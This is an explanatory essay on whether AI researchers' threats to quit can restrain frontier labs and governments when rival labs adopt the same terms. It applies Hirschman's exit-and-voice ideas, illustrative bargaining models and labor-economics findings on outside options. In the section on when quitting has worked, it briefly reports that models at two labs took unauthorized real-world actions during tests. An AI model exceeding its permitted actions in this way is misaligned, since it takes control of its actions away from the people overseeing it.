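# Quitting as a check on AI labs and governments when rival employers offer the same terms

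## How quitting can restrain an employer

Employees who object to what their organization does can sometimes change it by leaving or credibly threatening to leave. Workers in many trades have long used this tactic, and it became prominent in artificial intelligence (AI) in 2018, when Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage after staff protests and several resignations. Reis (2025) argues in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* that governments often gain more by relying on powerful AI companies than by constraining them, so some of the restraint may have to come from the people who build the systems. Quitting can also restrain a government that buys AI if its supplier cannot find staff willing to do the work.

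A worker's threat to leave is usually stronger when the worker has somewhere better to go. AI companies compete hard for the same people, which should strengthen a researcher's threat, but an offer from a rival helps little if the companies come to behave alike on the issue that troubles the researcher.

### The labs and their researchers

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their competitors include Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. The labs employ safety researchers, who study whether a model does what its makers intend, how people might misuse it and how to keep it under human control. Many employees outside those teams also worry about the technology. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier labs signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to Nolan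 (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*. So "safety-minded" here means anyone at a lab, on any team, who would put a safeguard ahead of speed or revenue.

AI researchers have some power because their skills are scarce. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, said in 2019 that researchers should "vote with their feet" because there were not enough of them to go around. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, opens with that remark and credits the community's early successes to a shared culture and a shortage of talent. Estimates of the worldwide talent pool at the time ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000 people, mostly reflecting disagreement about whom to count. Salaries were a better sign that demand exceeded supply, and they have since risen a lot. In 2025 Meta offered packages worth as much as $300 million over four years,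 according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Euronews (2026) found elite researchers gathering in a few frontier labs, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) described companies repeatedly hiring from the same small pool. In July 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic.

These figures show what a lab will pay for a few stars, and an ordinary safety researcher may be easier to replace. The shortage may also be temporary. Some researchers told Axios that they expect their bargaining power to shrink as AI systems take over the work of improving AI. Anthropic states in its investor prospectus, quoted in Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, that its models write "a large and growing share" of its code and increasingly perform its research, including safety research. If that trend continues,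 a threat to quit could become less effective even while rival labs remain quite different from one another.

### Exit, voice and the outside option

The terms *exit* and *voice* come from the economist Albert Hirschman. Exit means leaving an organization, or threatening to, because one objects to what it does. Leaving for more money or for health reasons does not count, and this distinction matters in a field where people change jobs often. Voice means trying to change the organization from within, by argument, petition or protest.

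Refusing a task can put a worker's job at risk. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026), written for teaching students, describes a common sequence in which a worker objects, then refuses the task, and the employer threatens dismissal. That threat may be enough to make a worker with a mortgage and a family comply. A worker who can bear some of the consequences can still affect what happens to the task. The ability to go without the job therefore matters well before anyone resigns.

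A worker's ability to restrain an employer by quitting depends on the *outside option*, the best alternative to the present job, whether at a rival, in another field or without work at all. *Leverage* is the power to change an employer's decision by making the employer worse off if it decides otherwise. Belfield borrows a definition of bargaining power from labor scholars: how much each side can make the other lose by holding out, and how much loss it can bear itself. Scarce skills increase the employer's loss, while a good outside option reduces the worker's.

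Finally, *convergence* means that rival employers become alike in how they handle safety and which uses of their products they permit. It doesn't include pay, so two labs can converge and still bid against each other for a researcher.

For example, a cook might work at one of a town's two restaurants, where the owner wants to sell yesterday's fish as fresh. The cook can argue (voice) or quit (exit). If the other restaurant throws its old fish away, the cook has a good outside option, and the owner, knowing this, may back down rather than look for a new cook at short notice. If the other restaurant starts selling old fish too, the cook can still move there, perhaps for better wages, but will be cooking old fish there as well, so the owner has less reason to believe a threat to leave over it. The cook might instead quit the trade, or stay in town and tell the customers.

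### What the employer loses

A resignation can hurt an employer in three ways: the employer loses the worker's labor, a rival gains it, and the public learns something. Each of these effects changes differently when rival employers offer the same terms.

The most obvious way quitting restrains an employer is through the loss of work. Research programs depend on trust, unwritten knowledge and teams that stay together for years. Axios reported that frequent departures interrupt projects, unsettle the colleagues who remain and leave companies paying repeatedly to recruit from the same pool of people. Belfield makes the related point that AI organizations cannot carry on with a skeleton crew. The damage is the same wherever the person goes next, even if they don't take another job. When rival employers offer the same terms, people may well be less likely to leave, but each departure does just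 as much damage. Safety staff may be an exception, because a lab in a hurry might not much miss, at least for a while, someone whose job was to find reasons for delay.

When someone who quits joins or starts a competitor, the old employer loses an employee and faces a stronger rival. ABC7's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI and formed the company in 2021, and that it has long presented itself as the more responsible lab. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, recruited 20 of its employees before announcing a rival startup in February 2025, according to Gulf Times. Murati's case shows how large the loss can be, though it was not a protest over safety.

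A researcher who objects on safety grounds will welcome a rival's gain only if the rival behaves better. If the two labs behave alike, moving still hurts the old employer commercially, but the researcher's work now supports the same conduct at another lab. A conscientious person will hesitate to make that move, which weakens the threat to leave. Joining a better rival also has drawbacks. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, wrote on resigning in September 2026 that Anthropic's staff understood the dangers but were "locked in a race to get there first". If Coxon is right, the departures from OpenAI that produced a more careful lab also added a competitor to the race.

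Coxon's resignation is the clearest example of a departure that informed the public. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, reported that the announcement drew more than 100 million views within days. An earlier resignation post by Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher who left OpenAI in May 2024, drew 6.1 million. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, reached roughly a million in 48 hours. Coxon also left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), so he could say that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation of the company. He still held shares in OpenAI. A warning that costs the speaker money is harder to dismiss as marketing, and two current Anthropic researchers publicly backed parts of his account.

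None of this required a better lab to move to. Coxon wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly," and their similarity, if anything, made the complaint more alarming. Public disclosure can therefore still restrain an employer when its rivals offer the same terms, even though threatening to join a rival no longer works.

A public warning from someone who quits affects the employer only if customers, investors or legislators act on it. Belfield thought companies that sell to the general public were more exposed to this than companies with a few large clients, and pointed out that nondisclosure agreements can keep people quiet even after they leave. Luck and timing also matter. Lichtenberg notes that leading figures had issued similar warnings since 2023 to much smaller effect, and that by September 2026 the public had already turned against data centers. Opinions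 can also spread through repetition, whether or not they are true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that the warning was sounder than Sharma's.

### Upward and downward convergence

Labs can become alike by all adopting the same safeguard (upward convergence) or by all dropping the same limit (downward convergence). In both cases, a researcher gains nothing on that issue by changing employers, but the two do not equally weaken quitting as a check on labs.

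In October 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter* reported that six AI companies had signed a White House accord. A shared commitment like this raises labs' standards to the extent that they keep it and it goes beyond what each would have done alone. Once every lab has adopted a safeguard, researchers who wanted it can no longer threaten to leave for a lab that has it, but they also no longer need to. If a lab drops the safeguard, the threat returns, because its staff can leave for any rival that kept it. Researchers who think the common standard is too low do lose leverage, because no lab offers more.

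When rival employers all weaken their terms, staff who still object lose the option of moving to a better one. The main example is the Pentagon contracts of 2026. According to Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, OpenAI, xAI and Google agreed to let the military use their models for any lawful purpose, and Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted similar terms. Google's managers could then tell objecting staff that other companies had done the same, and that refusing might bring legal and commercial trouble. A lab that restored limits on military use by itself would face those risks alone, so even an employer whose own staff dislike the new terms would find it hard to abandon them.

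Anthropic refused the terms, so not every lab had accepted them. Even one holdout matters a good deal, because it gives an objector at Google somewhere to go, provided it is hiring and needs that person's skills. But Coxon left Anthropic a few months later over the race to build ever more capable systems, in which he thought neither of his employers was acting responsibly. Labs behave alike on some issues and differently on others, so whether a researcher can move to a lab they find more acceptable depends on which issue they care about.

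### When the check has worked

Quitting has worked as a check when an employer or a government made a different decision because people left or might leave. A resignation does not count if nothing changed afterward, however brave or widely read it was, or if the change would have happened anyway.

Coxon's case could easily lead to the second mistake. OpenAI and Anthropic were taking steps to pause training around the time of the resignation, and a hasty reader might connect the two. Nolan's report on the resignation instead ties the pauses to unauthorized real-world actions that models at both companies had taken during tests, and to the July letter that followed. OpenAI had meanwhile begun training a more powerful model on August 28. *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) records that the chief executives of frontier labs called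 for a slowdown in the days after Coxon's post. But OpenAI's chief scientist had favored voluntary slowing in a post published just before Coxon's, and a call for a slowdown is not yet a decision to slow. Senators from both parties responded to Coxon within about two days, so the resignation did affect politics, but that is not evidence that either lab changed course because a researcher quit.

Quitting can help restrain an employer even when other causes contribute, as they often do. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* attributes Google's withdrawal from its drone contract to workers and the media jointly. In its account, workers leaked information, the press published it, and workers then signed an open letter. Fear of losing staff made the difference if Google would otherwise have kept the contract, but not if the letter and bad press would have been enough without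 it. Determining which is true requires evidence of what managers feared at the time, or a comparable case in which nobody threatened to quit.

The standard probably misses some successes. A manager who expects a walkout may never propose the contract, so no one resigns over it and there is no decision to reverse. By Nolan's account, Google grew wary of defense work in general after 2018, and any projects it quietly avoided would have left little evidence.

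Most of the evidence comes from four years:

- **2018:** Google employees protest against Project Maven, the Pentagon drone-footage program, some resign, and Google decides not to renew the contract.
- **2023:** OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returns within days after most of the staff threaten to leave.
- **2024:** Jan Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, leave the company amid disputes over the priority it gives to safety.
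- **2026:** Several AI companies accept the Pentagon's "any lawful use" terms over the objections of some of their own researchers, and Anthropic refuses.

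## Why similar employers weaken the threat to quit

Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) begins with a firm whose product has got worse. Some customers stop buying, revenue falls, and managers who notice the loss look for the cause and fix it. The customers don't have to explain why they left or even know one another. Hirschman thought this worked best when a firm had both alert customers, whose departure warned the managers, and slower ones, whose money kept the firm going while it recovered.

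Economists of the time admired exit and mostly neglected voice. Milton Friedman wanted to give parents vouchers for private schools so they could show displeasure by withdrawing their children instead of struggling through "cumbrous political channels". Hirschman answered that the direct way to express a view is to state it. He also thought easy exit could make an organization worse by removing the people most likely to complain.

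### Exit among equally bad rivals

When a public school declines, the parents who care most about education move their children first, if they can afford to. Those parents would also have organized meetings and written letters to the school. Hirschman saw something similar in Nigeria's state railway, which performed badly even though it competed with trucks. The most demanding shippers switched to trucks and stopped complaining, and because the government covered the railway's losses, the lost revenue put little pressure on its managers. Some managers may even welcome such departures because they receive fewer complaints afterward.

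The same could happen at a frontier lab. The researchers most troubled by a decision are probably the most likely to resign over it and to argue against the next one. After they leave, the lab has fewer internal critics, and its managers have less reason to expect future resignations.

Hirschman's case of equally bad rivals is the most relevant to convergence. Suppose every firm in an industry lets quality slip in the same way. Each firm loses some disgusted customers but picks up others from its competitors. No firm's revenue falls much, so no manager gets a warning. The customers keep switching in search of a better product that nobody makes, which uses up energy they might have spent complaining. Hirschman concluded that such customers could be better off with a monopoly, because they would at least all complain to the same firm.

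If three labs each lose ten researchers over the same contract and each hires ten from the other two, their headcounts stay the same, but all three bear the costs of turnover. Those costs soon disappear, however, because researchers who know that the rivals have signed the same contract have little reason to leave for a rival because of it.

### When the authority gives way

Hirschman did not formalize his argument, but political scientists later tried to. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) describes a game between a government and a citizen, which fits a lab and a researcher well enough.

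In the model, the lab first takes away something the researcher values, such as a limit on military uses of its AI models. This benefit is worth 1 to both sides. The researcher can leave and receive *E*, the value of the outside option, stay silent and receive 0, or protest, which reduces the researcher's payoff by *c*. After a protest, the lab either restores the limit or ignores the protest. If the lab ignores it, the researcher must decide whether to leave. The lab gains *L* whenever the researcher stays.

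The outcome follows from working backward. A researcher whom the lab has ignored will leave only if *E* is greater than 0. If the lab knows the researcher will stay, it ignores the protest, because it can keep both the benefit and the researcher. If the researcher would leave, the lab must choose between the benefit, worth 1, and the researcher, worth *L*, so it gives way only if *L* is greater than 1. The authority therefore concedes when the member has a credible threat to leave and the authority values that member more than the benefit it took.

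Suppose *E* is 0.5, protesting lowers the researcher's payoff by 0.2, and *L* is 2. The researcher does better by protesting (1 − 0.2 = 0.8) than by leaving at once, and the lab gives in. If *E* rises to 0.9, the researcher leaves, even though the lab would have yielded to a complaint. Clark and colleagues compare this to wealthy parents who could force a public school to reform but choose a private one instead. If every rival drops the same limit, moving no longer restores the benefit and is still a burden, so *E* falls below 0. The lab can then ignore the protest even though it needs the researcher as much as before.

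Employees' silence is poor evidence of how much their employer depends on them. East Germany's communist government looked secure for decades while its citizens stayed quiet. In 1989 Hungary opened its border with Austria, East Germans could suddenly leave, and protests filled the streets of Leipzig and East Berlin. The government's retreat showed that it had depended on its citizens all along. A lab whose staff have accepted a contract with little complaint might be in a similar position, and its managers could find this out only when a rival offered different terms.

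In the model's basic version, people protest only when they know they will win, so it can't explain a petition that managers ignore unless there is some uncertainty about how much the lab needs its staff. The model also leaves out persuasion, because the lab already knows what it has taken and wants to keep it. But Hirschman was thinking of decline that managers had not intended and would be glad to fix. A signed military contract fits the newer model better, while a safety test that a hurried team skipped may fit Hirschman's. In that case, a researcher with nowhere else to go could still get results by pointing out the mistake.

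### A bargaining model with invented numbers

The value of an outside option depends on several things, which a small bargaining model can separate. The model here is only illustrative, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose a researcher values a job at its pay plus θ times the employer's conduct. Conduct is a score from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the researcher has nothing to object to. The Greek letter θ (theta) stands for the amount of yearly pay the researcher would give up for one more point of conduct. Leaving costs *k*, which covers things like forfeited shares and the trouble of starting again. Over one year, the researcher gains by moving to a rival if:

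(rival's pay − present pay) + θ × (rival's conduct − present conduct) > *k*

If the two employers behave alike, the second bracket is zero, so the conduct term is zero however large θ is. The researcher then moves only if the difference in pay exceeds the cost of leaving. A researcher who cares deeply about the issue therefore has the same reason to move as a colleague who has never thought about it.

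Suppose the researcher earns $500,000, leaving costs $60,000, and the lab's conduct has just fallen from 8 to 4 because it accepted a contract. The table compares a researcher who would give up $30,000 for each point of conduct with one who would give up $80,000. The values for the three alternatives already include the cost of leaving.

| Choice | Pay | Conduct | Value if θ = $30,000 | Value if θ = $80,000 |
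|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | $500,000 | 4 | $620,000 | $820,000 |
| Join a better rival | $500,000 | 8 | $680,000 | $1,080,000 |
| Join an identical rival | $500,000 | 4 | $560,000 | $760,000 |
| Leave the field | $200,000 | 10 | $440,000 | $940,000 |

When a better rival is available, both researchers would gain by leaving, so the lab has reason to take their objections seriously. But it can keep them without restoring the old limit. The researcher with the milder objection would stay if conduct rose from 4 to 6, or for a $60,000 raise. If the contract is worth a great deal, the lab will offer the raise. Even a credible threat to quit over conduct may therefore only get the researcher more money, unless the researcher can convince managers that no sum the lab can afford would be enough. The researcher with the stronger objection would want another $260,000.

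When the rival is identical, neither researcher gains by moving, so each would lose the $60,000 cost of leaving, whatever the value of θ.

A threat to quit over pay still works. If the identical rival offers $600,000, moving is worth $40,000 more than staying to either researcher, and the present lab must respond. The researcher could ask for better conduct instead of a raise, but the lab can offer the $40,000, and someone who would be content with the money cannot easily hold out for better conduct. Competition for talent can therefore push up salaries while doing very little for safety.

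Only the researcher with the stronger objection would leave the field. That means giving up $300,000 in pay and $60,000 in leaving costs to gain six points of conduct, which is worthwhile only for someone who values each point at more than $60,000. A better rival would have attracted anyone who valued a point at more than $15,000. Convergence therefore weakens the threat most among people with moderate objections, who would change employers over the issue but not careers.

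All this assumes that the researcher objects to taking part in the conduct. Someone who worries about its consequences faces a different problem, which Hirschman discussed as one of public goods and evils. Parents can take a child out of a bad school but must still live among the people it educates. Similarly, a researcher who fears that a lab will build something dangerous does not escape the danger by resigning. The conduct term is then the same in every row of the table, so it cancels even when the alternative is to leave the field. The only remaining reason to quit is that quitting might slow the lab or change its decision. Hirschman thought that such people tend to stay too long, telling themselves that matters would be worse without them. He had in mind American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but did not resign.

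### One star and a hundred engineers

The employer makes its own calculation. It should concede when:

probability of quitting × replacement cost > cost of conceding

The probability here is the added chance that someone leaves because the lab refuses, since some people would have left anyway. Suppose giving up the contract would cost the lab $20 million, replacing a star researcher $50 million, counting research delays, and replacing an ordinary engineer $1 million.

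For a $20 million contract, *L* is 2.5 for the star, 0.05 for one engineer and 5 for a hundred engineers together. The lab should give way to the star if the chance of losing that person is above 40 percent. It should never give way to a single engineer, because even a certain resignation would cost only $1 million. A hundred engineers together are worth $100 million, twice as much as the star, and the lab should give way to them if each has more than a 20 percent chance of leaving. Clark and colleagues make the same general point that an authority can depend on one person or group and be quite independent of another.

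Now suppose a better rival is hiring. The star has a 50 percent chance of leaving and each engineer a 25 percent chance, so the lab expects to lose $25 million in either case and gives in. If the rivals then adopt the same terms, only people willing to leave the field remain a threat. If the chances fall to 10 percent for the star and 5 percent for each engineer, the expected loss drops to $5 million in either case, and the lab keeps its contract.

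As employers become more alike, conceding to staff may also cost a lab more, because it would be the only one refusing the contract. If that cost rises from $20 million to $40 million while the chance of resignations falls, both changes weaken the threat to quit.

The star and the 100 engineers have different advantages. Managers can't predict whether the star will leave, and some will concede a lot to avoid that risk. If the engineers decide independently, managers can predict that about 25 will leave, give or take four or five, and can start recruiting in advance. An organizer can also win over one star faster than a hundred colleagues, and one objector tried to win over a star during the 2026 dispute over Pentagon contracts. But a lab can satisfy a star privately, with money, more computing power or an exemption from the disputed project, and carry on with the contract. Private deals with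 a hundred people are harder to arrange, and colleagues soon hear about them.

Engineers gain most by acting together. If many leave at once, the lab cannot spread their work among those who stay and must hire replacements quickly, so each departure hurts the lab more than it would alone. But an engineer who announces a firm decision to quit raises the lab's expected loss only from $250,000 to $1 million, while bearing all the personal losses of leaving, so each would rather the others took the risk. Conditional pledges, which take effect only once enough people have signed, are one attempt to solve this.

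Staff have some leverage because managers can see what rival labs offer but not how much a particular researcher cares. In a version of their game with hidden information, Clark and colleagues found that members who would never leave can sometimes win concessions by protesting alongside those who would, because the authority can't tell them apart. In the example, a lab that put the chance of the star leaving the field at 50 percent would concede, even if the star had no intention of going. The bluff fails if managers learn the truth, and they can learn a lot from seeing a researcher stay through several broken promises.

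### Leaving the field or founding a new firm

Convergence weakens the threat to quit but does not end it, because the employer loses the same work when someone leaves AI altogether. Fewer people are willing to go that far, however. In the invented example, the lab used to worry about everyone who valued a point of conduct at more than $15,000 and now worries only about those above $60,000. The lab still has to listen if a fifth of its engineers are above the higher figure, but it can ignore them if only one in fifty is.

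High salaries make leaving the field more expensive. If the lab paid $1 million instead of $500,000, a researcher would have to value each point of conduct at more than about $143,000 before taking the $200,000 job. But after a few years on such a salary, a researcher may have saved enough to care very little about pay. This probably applies more often to stars than to ordinary engineers.

Researchers who dislike every existing employer can also found a new one. Suppose a new firm pays $400,000 and restores conduct to 8. It would attract anyone who valued a point of conduct at more than $40,000, including many who would never leave the field. It would also give everyone it might hire a better outside option, so the old lab's staff could bargain over conduct again even if no one else resigned. Anthropic's founding gave OpenAI's staff such an alternative.

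A new frontier lab needs investors, computing power and a group of people willing to leave together, so most individuals can't start one. The new firm also faces the same competition that made the older ones alike. If it accepts the same contracts or drops the same safeguards to keep up, the conduct term cancels again. The threat to found a company can therefore restrain an employer for a while, and for longer if the founders find a way to bind the new firm to its promises.

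### Whether blocked exit strengthens voice

Hirschman's own argument suggests a more hopeful possibility. If easy exit weakens voice by removing the keenest critics, then blocking exit should keep them inside, where they can organize. *Taking Voice Seriously*, by Schoppa, makes this point against formal models, arguing that they assume people have already solved the problem of acting together and so leave out how a lack of alternatives drives people to cooperate. A sharp rise in the price of water, for example, can bring crowds into the streets because nobody can do without it. Staying put also helps people form lasting ties with neighbors and colleagues, which make it easier to organize. Schoppa concludes that people have influence when leaving is easy or very hard, and have the least in between.

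*A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* (Gehlbach 2006) allows for part of this effect. The leaders of an organization choose a policy between 0 and 1, with higher numbers better for the members. If the members leave, they receive *m* and the leaders receive *b*, which add up to less than 1, so both sides lose something. Unorganized members can only accept or reject what the leaders offer, so they get *m*, just enough to keep them. Organized members bargain and split the gains from staying together, which brings the policy to (1 + *m* − *b*)/2. Organizing is worthwhile if the burden of doing it is smaller than the gain over *m*, which is (1 − *m* − *b*)/2.

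Suppose the effort of organizing lowers the members' payoff by 0.25, and the leaders would receive 0.2 if everyone left. With an outside option worth 0.4, the members get 0.4 without organizing and could get 0.6 by organizing. The extra 0.2 doesn't justify the effort, so they don't organize. If convergence cuts the outside option to 0.1, the members would get only 0.1 without organizing and 0.45 by organizing, so they organize. The leaders then concede slightly more than before, 0.45 instead of 0.4, but the members are worse off, with 0.2 instead of 0.4 after subtracting the effort of organizing. An outsider who cared only about the lab's conduct might prefer this result. But if the staff had already been organized, the same drop in the outside option would have cut their share from 0.6 to 0.45.

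The result also depends on the leaders still needing their members. If the leaders could get 0.6 after everyone left, the members would gain only 0.15 by organizing, so they would again stay quiet, this time with a policy of 0.1. Gehlbach gives the example of Russian workers in the 1990s, many of whom accepted long delays in their wages without striking. The delays were concentrated among firms that dominated the local labor market and had little to fear if workers left, so the workers had few other places to go and could expect little from bargaining. AI researchers are currently much harder to replace than those workers were, but the difference will shrink if AI systems take over more of their work.

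Gehlbach assumed that all members are identical, know each other's preferences and manage to organize whenever they would benefit from it. Real objectors differ, and leaders can exploit the differences. East Germany's government encouraged some of its most outspoken opponents to emigrate while it kept the penalties for protest high for everyone else. A lab could do much the same by offering its most outspoken critics generous severance packages to leave.

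Voice can also come from people whose objections are too mild to make them leave. A researcher who valued a point of conduct at only $10,000 would not move even to the better rival in the table, but might well sign a letter. In a model of investors and consumers, *Exit versus Voice* (Broccardo, Hart and Zingales, 2022) finds that engaging with a company achieves the best outcome for society if most investors are even slightly socially responsible, whereas divestment and boycotts do so only if everyone is significantly responsible. If most investors are purely selfish, exit works better, though neither method generally achieves the best outcome. The comparison with labs is loose because shareholders can vote on what a company does and researchers usually can't.

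When labs converge in conduct, researchers lose the option of moving to a rival on principle but can still move for money. People who could have formed a lasting group of critics still scatter whenever a rival raises its offer. That would put AI researchers near the middle of Schoppa's range, where leaving is easy enough to break up groups but does nothing about the conduct they object to. This is a reason to doubt that voice will grow stronger by itself as labs become more alike.

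### Threats to leave over a pause

Staff can also use the threat to quit against safety measures. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post on an online forum, considers a lab that has promised to stop developing more powerful models if it detects certain dangers. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work.) During a pause, the capabilities researchers who build those models would suddenly have little to do. Many have high status and long-standing connections within the lab, so they could rally colleagues against the decision or take their knowledge to a competitor that had not paused. A lab that expected this would have a strong reason never to pause. The post disclaims any real knowledge of how labs govern themselves, so its argument is based on incentives, not on evidence of what managers fear.

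The bargaining model gives the same result when the preference is reversed. Suppose the score measures the pace of research instead of conduct, and a capabilities researcher would give up $30,000 for each point. If the lab pauses, its score drops to 2 while its rivals stay at 8. Moving is then worth $180,000 to the researcher and leaving costs $60,000, so the threat to quit is credible. The lab created this difference by being more careful than its rivals. A single lab that slows down therefore gives leverage to researchers who want less caution, while those who want more caution have none when all the labs are equally careless.

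Paying staff in shares could strengthen the threat further. Suppose $300,000 of the researcher's $500,000 comes in shares, and a pause halves their value. The job now pays $350,000, while a rival's offer of the old package is worth $440,000 after the cost of leaving. Even someone who doesn't care about the pace of research would leave. For this reason, one commenter on the post urged labs to pay staff mainly in money that would keep its value if the work stopped, and another suggested that labs buy back shares they had already granted.

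The post also recommends that labs warn employees early about a possible pause, perhaps by running internal prediction markets on its likelihood, keep an up-to-date plan for reassigning them, and offer paid leave to those who are unhappy. One commenter proposed giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if the lab paused. Another thought this less difficult than it sounds, because software companies often move people between teams, and those who run servers or clean data could continue much as before. The relatively few researchers would be the hardest to reassign, and they are also the people a rival would most want to hire.

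If every lab paused together, each would find it easier to keep its capabilities researchers, because moving would cost them $60,000 and the pace would be just as slow elsewhere. The post recommends pause commitments between companies for a related reason, to prevent a race in which each lowers its standards to keep up with the others. Such an agreement would have to cover newcomers too. One commenter argued that only a few thousand people had ever been able to experiment with large computing clusters, and that this shortage would last only until tens of thousands more learned the work. A company outside the agreement could hire these newly trained people, or the experienced researchers left idle by the pause.

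## What labor economists have measured about outside options

Bargaining models predict that a worker with better alternatives gets more from an employer. Economists have tested this for pay, using records on millions of workers in several countries, and have mostly confirmed it, though the effects are often modest. Almost nobody has tested whether better alternatives also give workers more influence over what an employer does. The research is therefore a good guide to which alternatives strengthen a worker's position, but it offers little evidence on whether a lab would give up a contract to keep its staff.

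### Fewer employers, lower pay

Economists can study outside options by comparing pay in places where many employers hire for an occupation with pay in places where few do. Pay tends to be lower where there are few, but a weak local economy could both discourage employers and hold down wages. Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2024) addressed this problem in *Employer Concentration and Outside Options* by using large firms' national hiring campaigns.

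The economists illustrate their method with a hypothetical case. Suppose State Farm employs most of the insurance agents in Bloomington, Illinois, but few of those in Amarillo, Texas. If its brand improves nationwide and it hires more agents everywhere, employer concentration rises more in Bloomington than in Amarillo, for reasons unrelated to either town's economy. For each local market, the economists used large firms' hiring in the rest of the country to predict changes in concentration, and then compared wages. Economists call such a predictor an *instrument*, meaning that it shifts the suspected cause and should affect the outcome in no other way. Hiring more workers also raises demand for them, which should push wages up, so the economists adjusted for growth in local job ads. Any remaining demand effect would have made concentration look less harmful to wages than it was.

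The study measured concentration by squaring each employer's share of the job ads in an occupation and area and adding up the results. On the usual scale, a single employer scores 10,000 and a hundred equal employers score 100. In 2019 the median worker faced a score of 137, equivalent to about 73 equal employers. The worker at the 95th percentile faced 1,845, equivalent to between five and six. Across 443,493 combinations of occupation, metropolitan area and year from 2011 to 2019, going from the lower score to the higher one cut hourly wages by an average of 6.5 log points. (For changes this small, log points are close to percentages.)

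The loss was largest in the occupations that people seldom left. Schubert and colleagues used 16 million résumés to calculate how often people left each occupation when they changed jobs. In the quarter of occupations that people left least often, which includes nurses and security guards, the same rise in concentration cut wages by 10.7 log points, or about 10 percent. The loss was 7.5 log points in the next quarter, and only 3.1 and 3.4 in the two quarters that people left most often, which include bank tellers. They note a similar pattern in Prager and Schmitt's study of hospital mergers, where nurses' pay fell substantially but the pay of cleaners and caterers showed no detectable change.

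An example with invented numbers shows why the ability to change occupation matters. Suppose every job pays 100, and a worker who quits gets the next job at random but earns nothing if that job is with the old employer, which refuses to rehire. The old employer posts 60 percent of the ads in the occupation. If 90 percent of people who quit stay in the occupation, the worker can expect 0.9 × 0.4 × 100 + 0.1 × 100 = 46. If only half stay, the worker can expect 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 70, and can therefore bargain much harder even though the employer's share of the ads is the same.

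A safety researcher whose expertise is useful only to companies that train large models is like the nurse, and a general software engineer is closer to the bank teller. If five labs each posted a fifth of the ads for such researchers, the concentration index would be 2,000, slightly above the 95th percentile. If all five accepted the same contract, the researcher would have almost no employer to move to that behaved differently, but the engineer could still move to one of the many software companies outside AI. The shared contract should therefore weaken the researcher's threat to quit more than the engineer's, although the researcher is probably harder to replace.

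Jobs in other fields have a small effect on pay. When pay rose by 1 percent in the occupations that people commonly moved to, pay in their own occupation rose by about 0.1 percent. If the labs all offer the same terms, jobs in other fields are the only alternatives an objector has left.

The size of these estimates has changed as the economists revised their methods. In an earlier version of the same paper, Schubert, Stansbury and Taska (2022) estimated an average loss of 2.6 log points, with a loss of 7.3 in the least mobile occupations and an effect close to zero in the most mobile. Stansbury (2026) lists a further revision from July 2025, retitled *Employer Concentration and Wages*. The difference between occupations that are hard to leave and those that are easy to leave is large in both the 2022 and 2024 versions, so it deserves more confidence than any single figure.

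### Employers that do not compete with themselves

A large employer can also weaken its workers' alternatives because many of the other openings in the market are its own. Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin, in *Granular Search, Market Structure, and Wages*, modeled a worker who turns down an offer and keeps looking. If the firm is large, the next opening the worker finds may well be at the same firm, which can punish the refusal by choosing another applicant. The firm loses nothing by doing this as long as someone else has applied. The firm's other openings therefore give the worker no bargaining power against it.

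Jarosch, Nimczik and Sorkin fitted the model to Austrian data and estimated that this kind of market power lowers wages by about 2.6 percent, or 1,500 euros per worker each year. In an earlier version of the paper (2019), they had estimated a loss of about 10 percent. Both figures depend on the model's assumptions, including that workers cannot steer their applications away from a firm that is punishing them.

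For a researcher who objects to a military contract, labs that have all accepted it resemble one large employer. The researcher will find openings at every lab, but changing labs won't avoid the contract.

The 2019 version also simulated a merger of the two largest employers in each market. Wages fell at the merged firms and, by a smaller amount, at other firms, which now faced less competition for workers. Something similar could happen with labs' conduct. If two of three labs drop a limit on military use, staff at the third can no longer leave for a lab that keeps it. The third lab's managers then have less reason to fear resignations if they drop the limit too.

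Weaker outside options can hurt workers even when they don't stop anyone from quitting. In *The Long-Term Decline of the U.S. Job Ladder*, Engbom, Baksy and Caratelli (2026) linked rising employer concentration and the spread of noncompetes to a long fall in Americans' chances of moving to better jobs. They estimated that these changes cut real wage growth by 0.68 percentage points a year. They attributed only about a third of that to workers missing out on particular moves, and the rest to employers setting lower wages because they faced less competition. If employers' conduct follows the same pattern, most of the harm from rivals offering the same terms comes from decisions that managers make without expecting trouble from staff.

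### Which alternatives strengthen a worker

Counting employers treats everyone in an occupation alike, although some people may be free to move across the country and others may not. Caldwell and Danieli (2022), in *Outside Options in the Labor Market*, measured each worker's options separately. They used German employment records to see where people with similar characteristics, such as training, age, sex and home location, worked. By this measure, a worker has more options when similar people are spread across more kinds of jobs and more places.

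In simplified form, the measure is:

outside options index = −Σ *p* × log(*p*/*q*)

Here *p* is the share of similar workers in a given type of job, *q* is that type's share of all jobs, and the sum covers every type. The highest possible score is 0. Suppose an economy has four equally common types of job. Workers spread evenly across all four score 0, those split evenly between two score −0.69, and those all in one score −1.39.

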